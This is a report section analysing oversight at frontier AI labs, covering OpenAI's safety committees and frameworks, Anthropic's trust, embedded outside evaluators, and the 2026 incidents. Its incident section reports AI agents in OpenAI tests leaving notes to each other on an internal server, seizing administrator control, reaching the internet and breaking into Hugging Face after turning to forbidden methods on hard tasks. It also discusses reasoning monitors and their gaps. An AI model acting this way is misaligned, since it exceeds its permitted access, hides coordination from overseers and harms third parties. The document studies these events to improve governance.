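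A new review can displace a better one. *DOT Major IT Investment Governance Processes* (2013), an audit of the US Transportation Department, found that the department had relied solely on TechStat sessions instead of investment board meetings. The sessions covered individual troubled projects, while the board was supposed to look at all the department's IT spending together.

Managers may also split projects to avoid review. None of these audits measured how often this happens, but the Dutch €5 million threshold would make it fairly easy to check. If departments are avoiding review, an unusually large number of projects should have IT budgets just under €5 million. Agencies can also split projects for good reasons, as two did after TechStat sessions to deliver useful parts sooner. Researchers would need to check whether each part was useful by itself or worked only when the others were finished.

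## Who oversees safety at the frontier AI labs, and what have those bodies done?

The frontier labs have mostly designed the bodies that oversee them, whereas governments can order outside reviews of their own projects. At OpenAI, a group of managers gives advice, the chief executive decides, and a committee of directors can intervene. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Both companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices, and one of these evaluators has publicly disagreed with Anthropic.

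### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The rules cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff test what the model can do and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company.
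2. The SAG decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability, or asks for deeper testing.
3. If the model has reached one of these levels, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards.
4. The SAG recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision.
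6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical one also needs them while the company is still developing it.

The SAG has little protection from the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, because the framework denies it any power to "filibuster". These rules would let leadership decline to reappoint a member who kept recommending delays, though they are not evidence that it has done so. The chief executive therefore runs the company that builds the model, chooses the people who assess its dangers and decides whether to take their advice. Until a decision reaches the directors, nobody has the independent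 control that Fama and Jensen thought a large organisation needs.

The framework dates from April 2025 and is overdue for revision. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun to rewrite it because a model called Astra was close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that only wanted to look careful would probably have chosen something that used less computing.

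On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. The 2025 framework tells the company to halt development of such a model until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it didn't, and instead described safeguards for Astra when it announced the model's status. This may satisfy the wording of the rule, but OpenAI chose the standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it, much as EuroBank's committee raised its own project's budget.

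The SAG also depends on staff to do the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, the same people may still be doing the same tests in other departments, but the SAG would have no single team to hold responsible for the testing.

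### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The SSC began with much weaker powers than it has now. According to Carrier Management (2024), OpenAI's board created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its leaders included the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. By February 2025, the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

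The committee's powers became part of an agreement with the state in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that has a public mission as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who regard the reorganisation as a major loss for the public, describes the ones that affect safety:

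- The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a model release.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the company's board meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
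- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources that it reasonably needs.

These terms are unusual. Most boards have to protect shareholders' interests, and the IT Governance Institute's model committee could only advise.

The scope of the right of approval is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security". The clearest power is over releases, but halting a release would not have prevented the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, because the models that broke in were still in testing. The SSC's remit also includes the development of models, so its power to require other safety measures may apply to training and testing. To use that power, the committee would have to hear about a problem long before the company asks it to review a finished model.

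OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. This would be a stage gate for training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The gate's value depends on who approves the documents. If the team that wants to continue the run also approves them, the gate would be little better than TSB's attestations, which the bank's own executives signed.

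### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the SSC has changed decisions comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. He testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accuses OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

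Most research on steering groups has nothing this concrete. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, just as the US surveillance court changed far more requests than it refused.

The testimony still leaves out how many models the committee reviewed and how long the delays lasted. Two formal delays would be a fifth of the committee's decisions if it had reviewed 10 models, but only 4% if it had reviewed 50. Waiting a week for staff to finish a test is also very different from holding back a finished model for three months while a competitor releases one. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work at a trial in which OpenAI was defending itself.

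OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing technical secrets. Its agreements with the attorneys general require it to report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to state in the report when and how the SSC delayed a model.

### Part-time members and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC can use its powers well. Its September 2026 report assesses OpenAI's compliance with each commitment, and the results for the committee are mixed:

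| Commitment | Assessment | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can require safety measures and halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| The SSC has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
| The company supplies staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff who help the nonprofit oversee the company |
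| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year | To be determined | OpenAI had not named one |
| The company's directors consider only the mission when deciding about safety | Potentially noncompliant | The year's safety incidents |

The last assessment is the weakest. A company can have a serious accident even if its directors care only about safety, so the incidents don't show what the directors were considering.

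The concern about staff is more persuasive. All the SSC's members are part-time directors, and a part-time committee with no staff has to rely on the company for nearly everything it knows. The nonprofit has hired people to make grants and run its operations, but there is no public evidence that it has hired anyone to help oversee the company, though it may have done so privately. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is a strange description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop the company's releases, but he was answering a question about safety researchers and may not have been thinking of the SSC.

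The overlap between the boards is a structural problem. When the report came out, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's, so every other member of the SSC was a director of the company it was supposed to check. The same people could decide in one meeting that a release was good for the company, then have to consider in another whether to halt it. The rule that they may consider only the mission when deciding about safety formally reduces the conflict, because their duty is the same in both meetings, but they would still remember the commercial reasons they had just heard.

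David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. They can still be good overseers, since customers have good reasons to want a safe product, but customers may also want new models soon.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. His appointment suggests that OpenAI wanted more than reassurance.

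Christiano's appointment gives the SSC at least two members who can judge technical evidence about AI for themselves, so the others are less likely to defer to a single expert. He mentions a seat only on the nonprofit's board. If he does not also sit on the company's board, he is the second separate director that OpenAI had promised to name by late October. But his statement describes no new staff or powers for the committee. He asks people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that also applies to the SSC.

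### The board that fired its chief executive

In 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, a much stronger use of their power than halting a release. Altman soon returned, and two of the independent directors who had opposed him resigned.

Natasha McCauley, one of the two, explained the board's reasons in a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the board was worried about resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. She had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure when she joined the board in 2018, but it could work only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. Helen Toner, another director at the time, has said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

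This resembles the case of the Israeli company whose chief executive stopped reporting figures to the board when they became bad. The OpenAI directors noticed that they were missing information, which many boards never do. But they had no other regular source for checking a particular claim, so they had to judge whether to trust their own chief executive.

Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume this was true. Schizer said that no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is not evidence that the conduct occurred.

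The directors' testimony also has limits, because people who voted to fire a chief executive have an interest in showing that he deserved it. The trial also gave each side a reason to emphasise the other's faults. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty and that witnesses also criticised Musk's temper and technical competence.

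Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return seemed to lack the safety experience of those they replaced. At the end of 2024, the company told her it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of highly advanced AI. She left because she saw no opportunity to do the same work elsewhere in the company.

The 2023 dispute suggests that the power to dismiss a chief executive is poorly suited to everyday oversight. Dismissal can't fix a problem with one release, and the directors who use it may lose their own seats. A committee that asks for a two-week delay risks far less. That may be why the SSC has used its narrower power more than once, although nobody has yet seen what happens when it asks for something the chief executive strongly opposes.

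### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic also separates some control from share ownership. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the company's filing to go public keeps this arrangement but gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share held by their holding company. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

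Public shareholders will therefore find it hard to force Anthropic to take more risks for profit, and equally hard to make it more careful. Most of the protection depends on the trustees choosing good directors and replacing bad ones.

Like OpenAI's nonprofit, the trust can appoint directors, which gives it less direct control over a model than the SSC's power to halt a particular release. Trustees who disagreed with a decision could choose other directors later, but the model might already be in use by then. The trust could still matter a great deal if managers expected its directors to refuse an unsafe plan, but we can't tell from its voting rights alone whether managers expect this.

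### An evaluator that disagreed with Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator that a lab gives continuing access to its internal work, with some right to publish what it finds. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier labs called for such evaluators in September as a first step towards pacing AI development. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

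Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

METR had done similar work with less access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose a company's private information only with that company's approval.

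METR published two assessments of Anthropic on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's account of the danger that AI would greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The published disagreement is good evidence that METR formed its own judgment, but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed any decision as a result.

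The second assessment shows how confidentiality can limit the evidence that evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other companies develop AI faster. The concern is serious, since a safety report that sped up a competitor could make things worse.

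Readers have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check it. METR reduces this problem by listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. TSB's directors would have been much better off if the paragraph they received about the suppliers had also listed what the IT department left out.

METR's independence is also limited by its reliance on the labs for access. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. A lab that METR criticises could withdraw that access, which would make METR's reports much less useful. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic suggests that this risk has not made it timid so far.

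### What assessors can see and publish at OpenAI

OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with four organisations. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's "employee-level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive than he had promised. Transluce, one of the four, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

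OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors, which have quite different jobs:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
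| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests may have missed | Chooses its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to oversight. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps fix a training run is not the best judge of whether the fixes were adequate.

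The case for working inside a lab is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators can't check that by testing the model alone.

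OpenAI's limits on publication are strictest for models it uses only internally. Transluce will study at least one such model but may publish results only about released models, so its report would leave out any finding that an internal model deceives its overseers. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other private information. It decides whether to grant requests for more access and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

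Apollo Research has a different restriction. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from a careless remark or a misunderstanding. But employees are most useful to an investigator when they know something the documents don't include, and OpenAI could keep such a fact out of a report by declining to confirm it. Apollo is then allowed to say that OpenAI declined. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

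Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but thinks the company has not kept Altman's promise. Both points seem right. The six-week pilot can be improved on, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Until then, OpenAI can choose which parts of its work the assessors see.

Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings and can take complaints straight to the committee. This may be the most valuable term, although the public won't benefit from it directly. Unlike McCauley's board, the directors will have a source of information that doesn't pass through the company's managers.

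Assessors could also make up for some of the committee's lack of staff. Six people working for four months provide about 500 working days, whereas a committee of five who each gave two days a month would provide 40, including time spent in meetings. But the SSC would still need its own staff to investigate whatever worried it, because each assessor agrees the scope of its work with the company.

### What California and the EU add

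OpenAI's agreements with its assessors are voluntary, but the law now covers some of its governance. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The document makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law. In the EU, the responsible entity is OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the most serious risks. OpenAI must reassess the framework at least once a year. The company's lawyers manage updates and send important ones to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", which does not clearly give them the right to reject the changes. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

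Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down" version of the older one. Comparing the two gives a more mixed picture:

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of disaster | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Models covered | Includes important systems used only inside OpenAI | Mainly released models, with some internal risks |
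| Most dangerous models | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it where it judges this necessary and feasible | OpenAI may ask for outside input |

The new framework covers much smaller disasters and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the main list of risks. But it is weaker on internal models and on halting development, where the 2026 incidents suggest OpenAI needed stronger rules. The frameworks differ less on outside testing than they appear to, because the older promise already let the company decide when testing was necessary.

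OpenAI still uses both frameworks, and the new one refers readers to the old one for details of how the company decides on releases. But they may differ in legal force. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the new framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the old one may carry no such risk.

When a law enforces a company's own promises, the company can avoid penalties by promising less. For example, a company cannot break a commitment that it "may" ask experts for advice. The advantage of such a law is that the rules can change as quickly as the technology, and the duty to publish changes lets outsiders see when a company weakens them. Publishing the changes will restrain a lab only if customers, regulators or its own directors object to them.

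The EU arrangement could eventually provide a harder test. The Irish directors have their own responsibility for risk under the code, but they work for a subsidiary of the company whose models they oversee. If they objected to a model the chief executive wanted to release, the outcome would show whether their board can stop a release in Europe or only record its concerns.

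## What do the labs' 2026 safety incidents show about their oversight?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

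Investigators of a failed IT project would ask who knew about the problem, who could have stopped the work and what information reached the people in charge. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to partly answer these questions, although the company was investigating itself.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, many of them without internet access. In May they began leaving notes for each other on an internal server, and some of them reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both around 26 May.

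On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws, and linked it to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

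Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests after another alert, and on 20 July they found evidence that their own agents were probably responsible.

| Date | Who knew | Who could stop the work | What went further up |
|---|---|---|---|
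| Late May | An internal team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access | Unknown | Unknown |
| 27 June | On-call responders had linked the alert to the test | Unknown; the on-call staff gave advice | Unknown |
| 5–7 July | Responders and their leaders knew that agents had taken over the server | Responders took the server offline; unknown who approved the restart | The response leaders did not know about the message board |
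| 8–18 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nobody knew there was a reason to | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Responders, then executives | Responders stopped the tests | Regular reports to executives |

The third row is the hardest to explain. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had apparently connected it to the alert in June. Yet OpenAI states that the message board's existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the July response. The company's description of 27 June may include details that investigators worked out later. If it does not, what the on-call staff knew did not reach their own leaders within eight days, even though reaching a board committee would take many more steps.

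### Why the restart looked safe

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI at first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. The company later concluded that the models had turned to forbidden methods because their tasks were hard. The server takeover in early July probably looked like a security problem too, and by that standard the staff did well. Within about two days, they found the compromise, removed the exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and told the maker of its software about the flaw.

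Restarting was reasonable if a weak server was the whole problem. But if the models tended to look for a way around their limits whenever they got stuck, repairing one server would only delay them until they found another flaw, which took them about a day. Whoever approved the restart needed to know how the models had been behaving, but a different team had that information. Equifax had a similar gap between its security and IT departments.

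The decision to restart therefore probably mattered more than the advice on 27 June. If OpenAI had stopped the test in June, fixed the server and started again, the agents might still have found the separate, previously unknown flaw that they used in July. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to change the test conditions.

OpenAI could have made one such change with monitors it already had. These monitors read models' written reasoning, and OpenAI used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A director with no technical background could have asked which monitors were switched on during the company's most dangerous tests.

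### A warning that reached executives

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from 29 September. According to the report, two employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion to say they were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

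This looks more like the deaf effect than the mum effect, since the employees spoke up and the executives answered. The Times saw the messages, so there is little doubt that there was a warning. The claim that nothing changed depends more on the employees' account.

OpenAI's executives reportedly cited the release schedule, which has no bearing on whether the employees were right. TSB and the managers of Canada's Phoenix payroll system also accepted weaker testing to keep a launch date. Executives at a large company must get many warnings, though, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar ones turned out to be wrong.

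### What did the Safety and Security Committee know?

The public record does not show whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the agents' behaviour before July, or whether the executives passed on the employees' warning about monitoring. If even the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, part-time directors probably didn't either. This is an inference, and some directors may have had informal contact with staff.

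The committee's role after the intrusion is clearer. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, it said it was regularly briefing the SSC on new restrictions in its research systems and on their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune that the committee was overseeing the company's review (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). OpenAI also promised to take the completed review to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

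These statements are evidence that the SSC received information, but not that it changed anything. OpenAI's technical report describes the jobs of both bodies and states that the investigation and repairs went through the company's usual safety governance, but it gives no example of a measure that either body added, rejected or delayed.

A committee in this position may also have to oversee a review of its own conduct. A full review would examine why the SSC did or did not know about the events of May and June, and whether it had ever asked how OpenAI monitored its internal tests. TSB's board had the same conflict of interest and hired a law firm, which later criticised the board.

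OpenAI also hired outsiders, but mainly for other questions. The security company CrowdStrike helped to check the technical findings. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the agents, not the managers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's own report includes no reasoning from its employees. This omission is serious for anyone judging the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, because the report doesn't show what the staff thought the risks were or who they thought had to approve a halt.

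OpenAI does accept some blame. In the technical report, it writes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In a blog post published the same day, it says they "should" have, and admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It also says it is still reviewing the practices behind its response. A published account of that review would be more useful for judging OpenAI's oversight than further detail about the agents.

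### Two pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI then made three decisions that slowed it down. The first was about Astra, a model that the company said had no part in the intrusion. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

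On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Its rule on models at the Critical level also required a pause.

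This is fairly good evidence for setting limits in advance, as Keil and Mähring recommend. OpenAI first adopted the rule in 2023, long before it had such a model, and the rule seems to have had more effect than the employees' emails. Because of the pause, the company also moved staff to safety work and reported significant delays to its research.

The pause may have been too short. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour. Two days later, according to its announcement about Astra, it restarted a large run it had paused, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported in November that this second pause lasted until 1 October.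 The August controls had apparently not been enough, but OpenAI was at least willing to stop again less than a month after restarting.

The third decision was to hold back a finished model. On 28 September, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the danger of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, so the delay suggests that OpenAI had learned something specific from that incident.

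It is unclear who made any of these decisions:

- For the August pause, the company may have followed its usual procedure, in which the SAG advises and the chief executive decides, but there is no public record of what the SAG recommended.
- For the September pause, OpenAI said training would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It is not known who had to be confident.
- For GPT-6.1 Astra, researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision, but she may not have made it.

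The SSC may have required all three or learned of them afterwards. Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal delays doesn't show which, because he gave it in May, before any of the three happened.

Outside pressure is another possible explanation. OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 delay the day before a White House meeting on AI where its president was due to appear. The previous week, Sam Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026). A company under such scrutiny might have delayed the model even without a safety committee. The decisions were substantive because they changed what OpenAI did, but we can't credit them to its formal oversight without knowing more about how OpenAI reached them.

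### Who can stop a test now?

OpenAI's plan after the intrusion addresses the confusion of June and July. The company promised to set out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests that these points had been unclear, at least for an incident that involved both security and the models' behaviour.

The most useful change may be the new rule that staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Someone would then need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

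Suppose, for illustration, that stopping a test costs $100,000, an intrusion causes $20 million of damage, and stopping in time would prevent it. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of an intrusion is above 0.5%, so staff would be wrong to continue even if they correctly judged an alert 99% likely to be harmless. But if only one alert in 1,000 were serious, stopping for every alert would cost $100 million for each intrusion prevented. The rule therefore depends on alerts that are reasonably accurate, or on staff who can quickly dismiss the false ones.

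The company also has to count damage to others. If OpenAI expected to bear only a quarter of the $20 million, it would stop only when the chance of an intrusion was above 2%, even though the total damage would justify stopping at any chance above 0.5%.

By November, OpenAI had built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a sensible precaution against fast-moving agents, but the main problem in the summer was that the order to stop the tests came 22 days after the alert on 27 June.

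OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. These are stage gates, and the first covers internal use that a release review would miss. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was still in research, so it might not have reached either gate. For models at that stage, the more relevant protections are monitoring and OpenAI's new ban on live internet access during frontier training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools. In October, METR reported that it had examined OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found gaps.

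### Three dismissals

Monitoring can't replace employees who are willing to report what they see. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. But Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated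 with METR.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story to the press about models that are harder to monitor. Korbak says he tried to follow the company's policies on outside investigators while it was still writing them. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, and had been discussing this work with board members and senior executives. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

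Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI may know of facts that make this look worse. If her account is complete, though, employees could conclude that it is dangerous to report their own mistakes, which people are already reluctant to do.

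Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. A lab has good reasons to protect its secrets, and someone who works closely with outside evaluators has many chances to reveal too much. Privacy may also prevent OpenAI from defending itself in detail. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. The letter warns that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, although the people who wrote it had already left the company and have an obvious interest in that conclusion.

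There is also evidence that OpenAI's staff could speak freely, at least before October. According to the letter, 394 employees had signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development. Just three days before the dismissals became public, researchers' concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The dismissed employees also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the two organisations reached a new agreement in November.

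It is harder to tell whether people still report problems that could embarrass a manager. OpenAI could help by stating clearly what employees may tell outside safety organisations, as the letter suggests. The SSC could also compare how many concerns staff raised before and after October. A sharp fall would be worrying, unless there were also fewer problems to report. It is unclear whether the committee has investigated the dismissals or replied to the letter.

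The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, its main group for assessing catastrophic risks, in July, the same month as the intrusion. Constantin first covered the report on 17 August and added OpenAI's denial the next day. If the report is right, employees with a concern may have had a less obvious place to take it. Both accounts could be partly true if the team kept its name but lost people or duties. A list of its members and responsibilities in June and August would mostly settle the matter.

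### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

In early August, Meta also disclosed an incident, in which a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta said this happened because an independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly. Outside testers can find problems that a lab would miss, but the lab still has to check that their test environment is secure. TSB's directors had a similar problem with their supplier SABIS, whose readiness they took largely on trust.

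Anthropic also disclosed a security incident involving its AI, and has since given METR more access than OpenAI has. But Axios reports that earlier, in February, Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. OpenAI's August pause shows that such a rule can matter, but a lab can remove the rule before having to follow it, as Anthropic's change shows.

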